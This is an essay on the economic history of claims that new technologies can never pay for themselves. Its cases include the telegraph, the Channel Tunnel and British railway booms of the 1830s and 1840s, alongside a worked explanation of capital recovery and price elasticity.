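# The track record of arguments that a new technology can never pay for itself

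## What it means for a technology to pay for itself

A never-pays argument is a claim, based on costs and revenues, that a technology cannot repay what people spend on it. Engineers, officials, investors and journalists have made such arguments about railways, electric light, long-distance telephone lines, communications satellites, cloud computing, ride-hailing and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. Some of these critics were right, while others made calculations that were correct at the time but still reached the wrong conclusion.

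The electric telegraph was an early target of the argument that a new technology could never pay for itself. With a $30,000 grant from Congress, the inventor Samuel Morse opened a line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, and Congress then put it under the Postmaster General, Cave Johnson. According to *Cave Johnson*, a short biography by the historian of the US Postal Service (USPS), six months of operation cost more than $3,000 and brought in a few hundred dollars. Morse offered the telegraph to the government for $100,000 at the end of 1845, but Johnson turned him down. USPS's *Telegraph* (2008) quotes his reply that he was not satisfied that "under any rate of postage that can be adopted" revenue could match expenditure. Yet Johnson also told President James Polk that no other means of spreading news was nearly as good. He could hold both views because "pay" can refer to a technology's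 revenue or to its wider usefulness.

### Four meanings of "pay"

A technology can pay in the sense that:

- each unit sold covers its own running cost. A unit may be a ride, a call or a subscriber, and the revenue and cost of one more of them are the technology's unit economics;
- the firm makes an operating profit, which is revenue less running costs and depreciation (the yearly charge for assets wearing out), before interest and tax;
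- the first investors, who paid for the original construction, earn a normal return, roughly what the same money would have earned elsewhere at similar risk;
- society gains more than it spent. Economists express this as the social return, the gain to everyone, users included, as a percentage of the money invested.

The Channel Tunnel, which opened between England and France in 1994, covered its running costs and made an operating profit, but it did not pay off for its first investors or, according to the best-known evaluation, for society. Getlink's *2005 and 2006 results on a going concern basis* reports that the operating company, then called Eurotunnel, had revenue of £568 million in 2006. The company kept 59 per cent of that after running costs and made a trading profit of £220 million, but financial charges turned this into a net loss of £143 million. The pattern went back to 1997,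 when Eurotunnel made its first operating profit, £57 million, but interest on £8.5 billion of debt left it with a loss of £611 million, The Independent reported.

Thousands of Eurotunnel shareholders, most of them French, lost most of their money, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A restructuring in 2007 cut the company's debt from £6.2 billion to £2.8 billion, and The Independent later described the company as newly profitable. The tunnel was the same, but lenders had given up much of their claim, so the company no longer had to earn a return on everything spent to build it. An operator's profit today is therefore weak evidence that the construction paid for itself.

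*The Channel Tunnel* (Anguera, 2006) assessed the tunnel's effect on society by comparing the original forecasts with what happened. The forecasters accurately predicted the tunnel's share of cross-Channel traffic but overestimated the total market, and a price war with the ferries pushed fares down. Construction costs doubled. Travellers gained, mainly because lower fares transferred money to them from the owners of the tunnel and the ferries. Anguera concluded that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel.

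American railroads show the opposite combination, a poor return to owners and a large one to everybody else. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg 2024) estimates that the $8 billion of capital in US railroads in 1890 gave a social return of 48 per cent a year. The railroad companies captured only 7 per cent of that return, or about 3.4 per cent a year on the capital. A later lecture, *Amplified Gains from Transportation* (Hornbeck 2025), puts the social return at ten times the private one, which implies a private return of 4.8 per cent. Both figures are well below the 8 per cent that mortgages paid on average in that period. Most of the gain came from factories that expanded once they could reach distant customers and suppliers.

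The 48 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that fewer people would have lived in the United States without railroads. Hornbeck presents it beside an estimate, based on that assumption, that national productivity would have been 27 per cent lower. With the population held fixed, Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the loss at 5.5 per cent, plus 2.7 per cent for more expensive transport. The social return would then be several times smaller.

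### The revenue a project needs

Whether the first investors earn their normal return comes down to an inequality. In each year of the asset's life,

revenue ≥ running costs + K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

where K is the capital spent, r is the cost of capital (the yearly return investors expect, written as a fraction) and L is the life of the asset in years. The right-hand side is the required revenue. The fraction that multiplies K is the capital recovery factor, the share of an investment that must come back each year to repay it with interest over its life. It follows from setting L equal yearly payments, each discounted at the rate r, equal to the sum invested, as a bank does when it works out the level payment on a mortgage.

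At a cost of capital of 10 per cent, an asset that costs 100 units must bring in 10.6 units a year above its running costs to pay for itself over 30 years, or 26.4 units a year if it lasts only 5. The *Simple Levelized Cost of Energy (LCOE) Calculator Documentation* from NLR, a US government energy laboratory, notes that the share of capital to be recovered each year approaches the interest rate as the asset's life grows very long. Even an everlasting asset would therefore need 10 units a year, so extending its life beyond 30 years lowers the required income by at most 0.6 units a year.

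The cost of capital, by contrast, matters more for long-lived assets. Halving it to 5 per cent reduces what the 30-year asset must earn by almost two fifths, to 6.5 units a year, while the 5-year asset still needs 23.1. A critic of a railway should therefore worry most about the interest rate, and a critic of short-lived equipment about how soon it wears out or goes out of date. This is why disputes over AI spending keep returning to how long the chips last.

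Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, write the condition for AI infrastructure slightly differently: revenue must cover capital spending divided by useful life, plus running costs, plus a return on invested capital. If invested capital means the part not yet written off, the 5-year asset above needs 30 units in its first year and 22 in its last, instead of a level 26.4. The two versions require the same present value over the asset's life, but this one requires more in the early years, so a critic who tests a young project against the first-year figure sets a higher bar than the level payment would.

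Tax usually raises the revenue a technology must earn to pay for itself. *Equations and Variables in the ATB*, NLR's guide to the laboratory's yearly cost data for power plants, multiplies the capital recovery factor by an allowance for tax and depreciation to get the "fixed charge rate", the revenue that customers must supply each year per dollar invested.

A critic has to set six inputs to fill in the inequality: unit cost, price, volume, utilisation, asset life and cost of capital. Utilisation is the share of built capacity that is in paid use. A power plant that runs for half as many hours has twice the capital cost per kilowatt-hour. Higher utilisation cuts costs only up to a point. *Economies of Scale and Scope in Railroading*, a study of American railways, found that the cost of carrying extra freight fell by 30 per cent as utilisation rose to 55 per cent, then rose by 30 per cent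 as the network became congested.

### How a correct sum goes out of date

Suppose a company lays a telephone cable for $100 million. The cable lasts 30 years and can carry 100 million calls a year, and investors expect a 10 per cent annual return. Customers make 10 million calls a year, and the company charges $1.00 for each call and spends 60 cents handling it. The company has $4 million a year left after running costs but needs $10.6 million a year to recover the investment and provide the expected return, so a critic who says that the cable does not pay is right.

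The experience curve and price elasticity can each reverse the result of this calculation. The experience curve describes how unit cost falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. If unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time the total number of calls ever carried doubles, five doublings reduce it from 60 cents to just under 20. Price elasticity is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. A price cut from $1.00 to 40 cents multiplies the number of calls by 6.25 if the elasticity is 2, but by only 1.58 if it is 0.5.

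| | Today | Later, elasticity 2 | Later, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost per call | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Price per call | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Calls a year | 10 million | 62.5 million | 15.8 million |
| Utilisation | 10% | 62.5% | 15.8% |
| Left after running costs | $4.0 million | $12.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Needed to repay the capital | $10.6 million | $10.6 million | $10.6 million |

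The cable pays for itself if demand is elastic. But if demand is inelastic and rivals hold the price at 40 cents, the company ends up worse off than when it started, even though its costs have fallen by two thirds.

The critic could have gone further and claimed that no price would make the cable pay. That is also true at today's running cost. With an elasticity of 2, the best possible price is $1.20, which leaves only about $4.2 million. Johnson made the same kind of claim about the telegraph. A claim about "any rate" lets the price vary but holds the running cost fixed.

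Johnson had some reason to distrust cheap prices. Congress cut letter postage in 1845, hoping for a flood of new mail. By 1847 volume had risen only modestly, revenue had plunged, and his department faced a deficit of nearly $600,000. Britain's experience with cheap postage was only a little better. A manuscript in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln gives the British Post Office's gross receipts as £2,390,763 in 1839, the last year of the old rates, and £1,978,293 in 1847. Receipts were still 17 per cent down, although the Post Office was handling many more letters. A price cut raises revenue only if elasticity is above one, and elasticity has to be some way above one to cover the cost of serving the extra use.

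Timing also matters, because a technology may never repay the people now building it but still repay those who build it later. Suppose the improvement in the invented cable takes five years to arrive. The company earns $4 million a year until then and $12.5 million a year for the remaining 25, giving its investors a return of about 8.6 per cent instead of the 10 they expected. If the company had waited five years to build the same cable, it would have earned comfortably more than 10 per cent.

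### "Not at present cost" and "never"

Today's values of the six inputs are enough to show that a technology does not pay at present cost, but a claim that it will never pay also needs a reason why at least one input cannot change enough. The reason might be a physical limit, a market that is already full, or competitors who will take away any gain by cutting prices.

*Not even wrong*, a 2017 essay by the technology analyst Evans, draws a similar distinction about whether inventions work at all. Evans argues that neither "it doesn't work today" nor the reply that nothing worked at first has any value as a prediction, and he asks instead whether anyone knows what to do next. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft carried one person a few hundred metres, but bigger engines and metal frames were an obvious path to improvement, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The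 1960 rocket pack also carried one person a few hundred metres. It flew for only 21 seconds because adding fuel added weight, which required still more fuel, and almost sixty years of work extended the flight time to only about 30 seconds.

Evans's own example of the car phone shows a weakness in his test. In 1947 there was no path from a radio that filled the boot of a car to a cheap handset. By the late 1970s, computing and the idea of dividing a city into small radio cells had created one. Someone who said "never" in 1947 would have had a sound reason but would have been wrong thirty years later. "Never" is safest when a critic applies it to particular assets with a known life.

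### Scoring a past forecast

A historian can score an old argument that a technology would never pay for itself only if the argument includes a date, a number and a named party. The date determines which costs the critic could have known and which assets were then under construction. If the critic said "never" and gave no deadline, the working life of those assets is a fair one. The number may be a cost, a traffic figure or a required revenue, as long as it can be checked against later accounts. The named party is the one whose return is being judged. The Channel Tunnel, for example, counts as a success or a failure depending on whether that party is the operator, the shareholders or the travelling public.

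Johnson's claim meets these conditions better than most. It dates from the end of 1845, compares revenue with expenditure, and concerns the operator of one line between two cities. As far as anyone can tell, he was right about that line under the Post Office, which gave it up in 1847. As a forecast about the telegraph, his claim was badly wrong. By 1876 Western Union had more than 7,000 offices and $55 million of assets, and carried nearly 20 million messages a year, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. Johnson's figures came from a line that could carry only messages between two cities, so they couldn't show what a network would earn.

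The most famous forecast of this kind is much weaker evidence because its text is fabricated. In the usual story, Western Union turned down Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents in 1876 with an internal memo that called the idea "idiotic on the face of it". Wondermark's *True Stuff*, building on research by Phil Lapsley, found no trace of the memo in newspapers from 1876 to 1900 or in any document up to 1950. It seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal, where Richard Levine had combined two versions that engineers around Boston had been sharing. The story also usually names Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, but he was a railroad lawyer and the president was William Orton.

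A shorter text describing the telephone as having "too many shortcomings" to be taken seriously also circulates as the company's memo. The web collection *Quotes on the Phone* dates it to 1877, while Playing in the World Game's *Bad Business Decisions* dates it to 1876 and calls it "purported".

Orton probably did refuse an offer, though the $100,000 price rests on one recollection from 1915, by Bell's assistant Thomas Watson. But Western Union bought Elisha Gray's rival patents, hired Thomas Edison to improve on Bell's design, and had its own telephones in production the following year. In 1879 it signed a contract with Bell's company that split the business into telegraph and telephone markets (Hochfelder 2011, *Constructing an Industrial Divide*). A company that thought the telephone worthless would have had no reason to do any of this. Even if the memo were genuine, it would be hard to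 score, because it contains nothing about what a telephone service would cost or earn.

*A brief history of tech skepticism*, in strategy+business, lists fourteen sceptical quotations about technologies from locomotives in 1825 to the iPhone in 2006, as proof that clever people dismiss new things too soon. None of them compares a cost with a revenue, and the list gives only a name and a year as the source for each. The compiler also chose the quotations because they were wrong, and left out sceptics who were right about products now forgotten, so the list cannot show how often sceptics are wrong.

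## British railways of the 1830s, where the doubters were wrong

Between 1835 and 1837 Parliament approved about 1,700 miles of new railway, though only 338 miles were open at the end of 1835. John Stuart Mill and John Ramsay McCulloch, two of the leading economists of the day, liked railways but doubted that investors would earn a return. By the mid-1840s most lines were paying one. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls their scepticism reasonable but almost completely wrong.

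### What investors knew in 1835 and 1836

Nearly all the evidence that railways could make money from passengers came from one 30-mile line, the Liverpool and Manchester, which opened in September 1830. Its promoters had planned it for freight, and an early prospectus did not mention passenger revenue. Odlyzko (2010) recounts in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that about 450 people a day had travelled between the two cities by stage-coach. Within 21 months of opening, the railway was carrying between 1,050 and 1,200 a day. It had cost two and a half times the first estimate of £510,000 but was still profitable. In April 1836 The Spectator, a London weekly, reported that the line's dividends had averaged 9 per cent and that a £100 share now sold for £240. It also noted that few other railways were finished, and warned readers against promoters who drew "a nice-looking line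 between two important places" and called it a scheme.

Investors then backed lines almost four times as long. The London and Birmingham was planned to run 111 miles, and the Great Western, from London to Bristol, 116. The full London and Birmingham line did not open until 1838, by which time Parliament had approved almost every other line of the boom.

Buying a share also committed the buyer to years of further payments. A typical share had a face value of £50, and the first buyer put down a deposit of perhaps £2. Once construction began, the company issued "calls" for another £3 or £5 every few months until the holder had paid the full £50. Anyone who bought the share before then took on the remaining calls, and the company could sue holders who did not pay, or confiscate their shares. At the height of the excitement, investors had committed to pay more than 8 per cent of a year's national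 income.

### Mill's and McCulloch's doubts

In April 1836 Mill thought it "absurd to suppose" that the Great Western and the London and Southampton, which both ran from London towards the west and south, could both pay. He thought it "just possible" that one might if the other did not exist. He also called profit to the subscribers the "unerring test" of a railway's usefulness. American railroads later had a small private return and a large social one, which showed that profit can fall far short of usefulness.

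In early 1837, McCulloch made a broader and more careful forecast. He wrote that unless someone soon found a much cheaper way to build, it was not very likely that half the projects then under way would "afford a remunerating dividend, at least for some considerable period". He expected the best lines, such as London to Birmingham, to earn an ample return, but later than their shareholders hoped.

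Both men had good grounds. Engineers' estimates were notoriously low, and the science lecturer Dionysius Lardner, a railway enthusiast, told investors in 1835 that the real cost always exceeded them. Liverpool and Manchester had unusually close commercial ties, so their traffic was a poor guide to traffic elsewhere. The newspaper John Bull argued that many of the line's passengers were riding out of curiosity and would stop. This was a reasonable concern, since the Thames Tunnel, which opened in 1843, attracted crowds of sightseers but never enough regular traffic to pay. McCulloch had earlier doubted both railways and steam carriages on ordinary roads, and he was right about the carriages, which disappointed their backers.

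In 1836 a correspondent of the Mechanics' Magazine who signed himself "H." complained that promoters always assumed their line would take every traveller and every ton of goods on its route. He was discussing a proposed bridge across the English Channel, and his complaint fits the Channel Tunnel, whose forecasters did not expect the ferries to compete so well. It also fits the railways' freight business, because canals cut their charges and improved their service, but it does not fit their passenger business. Trains were cheaper than stage-coaches and two or three times as fast, so the coaches could not compete effectively.

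### Twice the cost and nearly the expected revenue

The historian M. C. Reed compared the 1836 forecasts for six railways with their results in 1843. Together the six accounted for about a sixth of the capital in British railways. Odlyzko added up Reed's figures:

| | 1836 estimate | 1843 result | Result as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.69 million | £11.60 million | 204% |
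| Passenger revenue | £613,000 | £554,000 | 90% |
| Goods revenue | £433,000 | £287,000 | 66% |
| Running costs | £461,000 | £320,000 | 70% |
| Profit before interest | £585,000 | £520,000 | 89% |
| Profit as share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% | |

In 1843 the six lines' total revenue was a fifth below forecast, with individual lines earning between 60 and 106 per cent of their estimates. Revenue per mile across the whole industry rose by 13.5 per cent over the next two years, and the same growth on these six lines would have brought them to about 91 per cent of forecast by 1845. The line from Glasgow to Ayr was still 36 per cent short that year. Even so, Odlyzko considers the forecasts more accurate than those that planners make for large transport projects today.

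McCulloch was therefore right about costs, which nobody found a way to reduce. The lines survived the overrun because capital was cheap. Government bonds yielded about 3 per cent in the mid-1840s, and investors would accept about 4 per cent on somewhat riskier shares, so a long-lived railway had to earn only about 4 per cent of its cost each year. The £585,000 profit forecast for the six lines would have justified spending up to £14.6 million, or 2.6 times the estimate. The companies spent twice the estimate, earned slightly less than forecast, and returned 4.5 per cent a year, just above the 4 per cent they needed. If investors had required 10 per cent, the lines would have failed badly. Neither Mill's passage nor McCulloch's gives a figure for the overrun the lines could bear.

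Returns then improved. Odlyzko cites a study by Campbell of 52 established railways, whose dividends rose from 4.3 per cent of paid-in capital in early 1843 to 7.3 per cent in July 1847. Shareholders got much less than the 10 to 15 per cent that promoters had promised, but more than they would have earned from government bonds. The 7.3 per cent may overstate returns, because companies put the cost of new branches in separate accounts, which kept the dividend on the older lines high. Auditors and shareholders had also uncovered many accounting irregularities by the end of the decade. Arnold and McCartney, who counted all the capital in the industry and used stricter modern measures, found a return on equity of 4.4 per cent in 1843 and 5.1 per cent in 1844.

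### Counting coaches and doubling them

The revenue forecasts came from men known as traffic takers. Constantine Moorsom, a secretary of the London and Birmingham Railway, devised their method for the company's 1832 hearings in Parliament, and the engineer Peter Lecount supervised the count. Lecount later described the procedure in *Railways*, an article for the 1842 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica.

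A company posted one man by day and another by night along the route for two or three weeks. They recorded every vehicle, roughly how many people or how much freight it carried, and where it was going. The company's secretary checked that no fair, race or election had inflated the numbers, then worked out which travellers would gain by switching to the railway. Lecount assumed that trains ran at 20 miles an hour and coaches at 10, so a mile by rail counted as half a mile by road. A traveller from Bedford to London could take a coach 15 miles to the station at Wolverton and then a train for 51 miles, the equivalent of 40½ miles by road. The direct road was 52 miles, so the railway saved over an hour and the company could count Bedford's passengers. The two routes from Hatfield took the same time, so the company had to leave Hatfield out.

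The traffic takers then doubled their count of coach passengers, because they expected faster and cheaper travel to encourage more people to make the journey. They generally assumed no such growth for goods. They had little evidence for the doubling. Traffic on the Liverpool and Manchester had nearly tripled, so the London and Birmingham's secretary presumed that his line would attract at least twice as many passengers as the coaches did. Parliament passed the company's bill in 1833, and later promoters cited the figure as a precedent. Lecount himself called using such a ratio "very uncertain", since the increase on different lines had varied up to eighty to one.

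The Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway shows how a method with several wrong assumptions could give a good answer. Its 1838 forecast implied 170,711 passengers in half a year, each travelling 29 miles on average and paying 2 pence a mile (there were 240 pence in a pound). Odlyzko compares this with the first half of 1843:

- 256,108 people travelled, 50 per cent more than forecast;
- the average trip was 23.3 miles, 20 per cent shorter than forecast;
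- the average fare was 1.31 pence a mile, 35 per cent lower than forecast.

The product of these figures is 79 per cent of the forecast revenue. Growth closed almost all of the remaining gap, and in the year to June 1845 passengers brought in £82,300 against a forecast of £82,600. On most other lines, fares were closer to 2 pence, trips were only a little over half as long as expected, and passenger numbers exceeded the forecast by more than on this line.

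The errors cancelled partly because price elasticity linked two of them. Low fares were one reason so many people travelled, and Odlyzko thinks there would have been far fewer passengers at 2 pence a mile. But the method also assumed that traffic would jump when a line opened and then stay level, whereas it grew every year. Revenue took several years to reach the level forecast for the first year or so of service, and then exceeded it.

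Short trips also explain why Mill was wrong about competition. He was probably thinking of travellers to Exeter, Plymouth and Penzance, in the far south-west, who could have taken either railway for the first part of the journey, but they were a small part of the traffic. Most passengers got on or off at stations along the way, where the two lines did not compete, and by the end of 1843 both were paying very well. Mill's reasoning was correct, but he assumed, as the promoters did, that most passengers would travel from one end of a line to the other. The public did not learn otherwise until the late 1840s.

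### One share in the London and South Western

Parliament approved the London and Southampton, one of the lines Mill doubted, in 1834, and it later became the London and South Western Railway. Odlyzko follows an imaginary investor who bought one original £50 share, paid every call and took up a proportionate part of each new share issue. By June 1835 the investor had paid £10 for a holding that the stock market valued at £5.50. For most of the next two and a half years, the market price stayed below the amount paid in.

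Costs overran, and the company raised more money by selling new shares, some at half price to existing shareholders. By the end of 1843 the investor had paid £95.50, almost twice the sum expected at the start, and owned 2.31 shares worth £172. The dividend for the second half of 1844 was equivalent to 9.7 per cent a year on the money invested.

Odlyzko's comparison ignores how long the gain took. But even if the investor had paid the entire £95.50 in June 1835, the rise to £172 would have returned about 7 per cent a year before dividends. Since the calls came gradually, the actual return was higher. This company did better than most, however, and part of the gain came from the half-price shares. Someone who paid only the calls on the original share ended 1843 with a holding worth about 50 per cent more than it had cost.

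### The years when the critics looked right

Anyone judging Mill and McCulloch's doubts between 1837 and 1842 would probably have agreed with them. A financial panic in 1837 began a depression that lasted until late 1843. Railway spending peaked in 1838 and 1839, at about 2 per cent of national income a year, when many lines had no service to sell. In 1838 the politician and road expert Henry Parnell wrote of a "general opinion" that few of the railways would ever repay their cost. By January 1840 shareholders had paid £18.0 million into a large group of the principal lines, excluding the three that had been open longest, and the market valued their shares at £14.9 million. A Bristol and Exeter share on which holders had paid £40 sold for £15. Some owners paid other people to take their shares, to escape future calls for capital.

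These prices were poor evidence about whether the lines would eventually pay, because any railway under construction has costs but no revenue. The London and South Western did not fully open until May 1840, six years after Parliament approved it. McCulloch had allowed for a delay with the words "at least for some considerable period", and he was right for about six years, but his forecast was wrong over the working life of the railways.

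The delay also determined which investors gained. First investors who could not meet the calls and sold during the depression often lost heavily. Those who could afford to wait gained, and people who bought during the depression and held on until 1845 did very well.

Shareholders had to pay when companies called for more capital, which helped the lines survive until they could earn money. Odlyzko doubts that shareholders would have kept paying if they had been free to decide each time. They could vote to abandon a line but rarely did, because they had already sunk large sums in it. By the end of the depression, companies had opened about 2,000 of the 2,200 miles that Parliament had approved. About three quarters of the money was equity, so low share prices hurt the owners without forcing most companies into bankruptcy.

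### Missing from the histories of bubbles

Most histories of financial manias leave this episode out or get it wrong. Odlyzko checked whether a selection of well-known books reported that the boom met well-founded scepticism, that investors kept paying for years after the crash, and that the lines succeeded. He found that only one, *British Transport* by Dyos and Aldcroft, covered all three well, and it did so very briefly. The list of ten great bubbles in the 2005 edition of Charles Kindleberger's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* includes no British railway boom. The investor Jeremy Grantham studied 28 manias and reported that prices had returned to trend in every one. Railway shares in the 1830s fit that pattern, but share prices alone do not show that construction continued after the crash or what the finished lines earned.

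The 1830s boom is neglected partly because of how authors choose their cases. Kindleberger wrote that he was interested only in financial crises, which excluded a boom that ended in working railways and steady dividends. Odlyzko accepts that the 1830s may be an exception, particularly because shares rather than debt paid for most of the building. But counting from these books would make sceptics seem right almost every time, just as counting from strategy+business's list of quotations would make them seem always wrong. Most of the histories focus on the far larger railway boom of the 1840s, which ended in heavy losses.

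## Railways after 1845, where the doubters were right

The success of the 1830s lines persuaded investors to fund a second, much larger boom, known as the Railway Mania. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Parliament approved another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Companies spent £44 million on construction in 1847, about 7 per cent of national income, but share prices had already begun to fall. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports that the best-known index of railway shares fell 64 per cent, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849.

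The novelist Charlotte Brontë and her sisters put most of a small inheritance into the York and North Midland Railway. Their £50 shares once reached £120 and paid 10 per cent for some years. By the end of 1849 the shares had fallen to £20, and Brontë doubted that the company would pay any dividend for that half-year.

### The revenue that investors needed

By August 1846 anyone could have estimated how much capital the railways would soon have to earn a return on. The lines already open had raised £71 million by late 1845, companies still building had authorised capital of £51 million, and Parliament approved another £95 million of shares in the 1846 session. The total was £217 million, before any cost overruns. Odlyzko therefore treats £200 million as the least that investors should have expected the railways to spend by 1850, and £400 million as what the enthusiasts had in mind. Many enthusiasts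 thought railways would soon replace most of Britain's 25,000 miles of toll roads, and building 20,000 miles at the promoters' figure of £20,000 a mile would cost £400 million.

Railway investors hoped for 10 per cent a year, because a few of the best lines paid it. In August 1846 George Carr Glyn, chairman of the newly merged London and North Western Railway, told shareholders that he personally doubted the existing dividend could last. Many hurried to the stock market, and the shares fell from about 235 to 223 within two days.

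A 10 per cent return on capital of £200 million to £400 million is a profit of £20 million to £40 million a year. If running costs take a third of revenue, as promoters had assumed in the 1830s, revenue must equal 15 per cent of the capital. The industry therefore needed revenue of £30 million to £60 million a year by about 1850, compared with £6 million in 1845.

Traffic takers forecast that the lines approved in 1845 would bring in £4.67 million of revenue and £2.85 million of profit on £40.9 million of capital, a return of 7 per cent. At the same ratio, the roughly 8,000 miles approved from 1844 to 1846 would bring in about £18 million a year, and the whole industry £24 million. Most investors took these forecasts as a safe minimum and hoped for more.

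A forecast return of 7 per cent also left less room for error than the forecasts of the 1830s. The six lines that Reed studied could have cost 2.6 times their estimates and still returned the 4 per cent that investors needed. The lines of 1845 could cost only 1.7 times their estimates and still return 4 per cent, provided they earned all the forecast revenue.

### Lardner's calculation

The clearest warning came from Dionysius Lardner, the science lecturer who had warned investors about costs in 1835. Writing in the Edinburgh Review in October 1846, he observed that existing lines took in about £3,000 a mile each year, which gave an average profit of only about 5 per cent. Parliament had by then approved some 9,000 miles. For those lines to pay the same 5 per cent, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on them, £17 million on passenger fares and £10 million on moving goods. The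 number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million.

Lardner required a return of only 5 per cent, half what investors wanted, and based his calculation on what railways had actually cost. He put running costs at 42 per cent of revenue, so revenue of £3,000 a mile would leave £1,740. That is a 5 per cent return on about £35,000 a mile, roughly what the established lines had cost and far more than the £20,000 that promoters were quoting for new ones.

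But Lardner never wrote that the £27 million was out of reach. He spent about 200 words of a 25,000-word article on the calculation, remarked that the subject opened "many curious and interesting views", and moved on for lack of space. Odlyzko found only one British reviewer who picked out the passage, and that reviewer reprinted it without comment. Two Americans did understand what it meant for British investors.

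Lardner was also poorly placed to make the argument. The article was unsigned, but several reviewers recognised his style, and the public remembered him as the man who had argued that steamships could not cross the Atlantic shortly before one did in 1838.

### A ceiling built from coach traffic

Lardner showed how much revenue the new lines needed, but not how much they could expect. Odlyzko supplies that figure with the traffic takers' own method from the 1830s, which doubled the number of coach passengers. The government taxed stage-coaches according to their licensed capacity and routes, so the tax office had good records of how many people they could carry. *Progress of the Nation*, a well-known statistical work by G. R. Porter, had published the totals in 1838. The calculation runs as follows:

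- the coaches licensed at the end of 1834 could provide 597 million passenger-miles a year (one passenger-mile is one person carried one mile);
- coaches ran about three-fifths full, which gives 358 million passenger-miles;
- doubling that figure and charging 2 pence a mile gives just under £6 million a year;
- adding coaches within Scotland raises this to about £7 million, and leaving out the roads that the approved railways would not replace brings it back to £6 million at most;
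- goods earned railways 56 pence for every pound from passengers in 1845 (in decimal terms), which adds about £3 million.

The method therefore gives about £9 million a year for the whole country, while the traffic takers' line-by-line forecasts totalled £24 million. Odlyzko thinks the most likely reason is double counting. Each company counted the coaches on its own route and assumed it would carry all their passengers, but its rivals counted many of the same coaches. Each forecast could therefore be reasonable on its own even though they could not all come true. The promoters of a branch line to Harrogate, in Yorkshire, expected it to have no competitor and to earn £20,000 a year. It earned £10,557 because two other railways also reached the town.

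"H." complained in the Mechanics' Magazine that railway promoters expected to take all the traffic on their routes. The complaint was wrong about passengers when railways competed with coaches, but right once they competed with each other.

### What the railways earned

Revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, from just under 7,000 miles of railway:

| | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| Actual, 1845 | £6 million |
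| Ceiling from the coach-based method | £9 million |
| Actual, 1851 | £14.4 million |
| Traffic takers' forecasts, added together | £24 million |
| Lardner's 9,000 miles, earning 5 per cent | £27 million |
| Investors' hopes, 10 per cent on £200 million | £30 million |
| Investors' hopes, 10 per cent on £400 million | £60 million |

A ceiling of £9 million on railway revenue, set in 1846, would have been proved too low within five years, because the traffic takers' method ignored growth after a line opened. Passengers paid about a quarter more than the method estimated, partly because of visitors to the Great Exhibition in London, and goods revenue was more than twice the estimate.

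The comparison with what investors needed holds up much better because the gap was so wide. Revenue per mile had grown by 13.5 per cent between 1843 and 1845. Growth at that pace would have raised £9 million to about £13 million by 1851, close to the actual result. To reach even £30 million, revenue would have had to grow by more than 20 per cent a year. Some promoters claimed that railways quadrupled coach traffic, but even that assumption, with goods in proportion, gives less than £19 million.

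Running costs took about half of revenue, which left roughly £7 million of profit on £253 million of capital. That return of under 3 per cent was no better than government bonds paid. The new lines cost 50 to 100 per cent more than the promised £20,000 a mile, and most earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile instead of £2,000. The East Anglian Railway, one of Odlyzko's more extreme cases, expected to spend £8,786 a mile but spent £18,342. Its revenue in 1855, before running costs, was less than 4 per cent of its construction cost.

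Many later writers blamed the poor returns on fraud, particularly by George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, whose false accounts and theft from shareholders came to light in early 1849. Odlyzko accepts that false accounts hid the poor returns for a while but argues that fraud did not cause them. Construction costs stayed just as high after the crash, when shareholders were watching closely and professional accountants had begun to audit the companies.

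### Morrison's correct forecast

James Morrison, a member of Parliament who campaigned for lower fares, made a much more hopeful forecast in 1846 that also came true. He noted that interest on the national debt was about £28 million a year, and that £560 million of railway capital earning 5 per cent would produce the same sum. He thought railway profits might match or exceed it "in some 20 or 30 years". Total railway capital reached £560 million in 1872 and operating profit reached £28 million in 1875, with a return between 4.4 and 4.8 per cent in those years.

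Morrison wanted to persuade Parliament to grant railways only for a fixed term, as France did, so that the state would eventually inherit the profits. Unlike most people at the time, he understood that traffic would keep growing every year. But he did not mention that railway investors were counting on profits of about the same size by 1850.

A delay of 25 years greatly reduces what a profit is worth to an investor. At a cost of capital of 5 per cent, £28 million due in 1875 was worth only £6.8 million in 1846. The investors of the 1840s did not own all of that profit either. They had supplied about £246 million by the end of 1850, so more than half of the £560 million came later and also had a claim on the earnings.

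Ordinary shareholders did worse than railway investors as a whole. Many established companies bought or leased other lines because they expected high profits. They also borrowed at high rates and issued preference shares, whose owners receive their dividends first. Lenders, preference shareholders and the owners of the acquired lines nearly always did well. Ordinary shareholders with no more money to invest, such as the Brontës, got what remained. The Economist wrote in 1855 that railways were an honour to the country mechanically, but that "commercially, they are great failures".

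### Why the warnings missed the problem

The Mania had plenty of critics, but most of them worried about how the country would pay for construction. The Economist warned in April 1845 that railways would draw capital away from other uses, and in July The Times asked "whence is to come all the money" for the projected lines. Both papers and Morrison thought the country could afford about £20 million a year, or £30 million at a stretch, while Hudson talked of £70 million. Supporters replied that a poorer Britain had spent over £100 million in 1814 to fight Napoleon.

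These critics had a point, since many people partly blamed railway spending for the financial crisis of 1847. But investors did find the money. Modern estimates of yearly spending add up to £120 million from 1845 to 1848. Warnings about funding gave investors no reason to doubt that the finished lines would be profitable. Many concluded that share prices were low only because of the calls for more capital, and that prices would recover once construction stopped. Odlyzko suspects that the warnings may even have encouraged investment.

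A few people doubted the expected profits, but usually without numbers. The Era, a weekly newspaper owned by the pub trade, warned of a bubble before the larger papers did. The Spectator asked in late 1845 how many of the lines would earn enough from fares. McCulloch, whose doubts about the 1830s lines had proved wrong, wrote in mid-1846 that a very large proportion of the schemes likely to win approval "can hardly fail of being ruinous to their projectors". He was right, and if anything too mild, because the established lines suffered as well.

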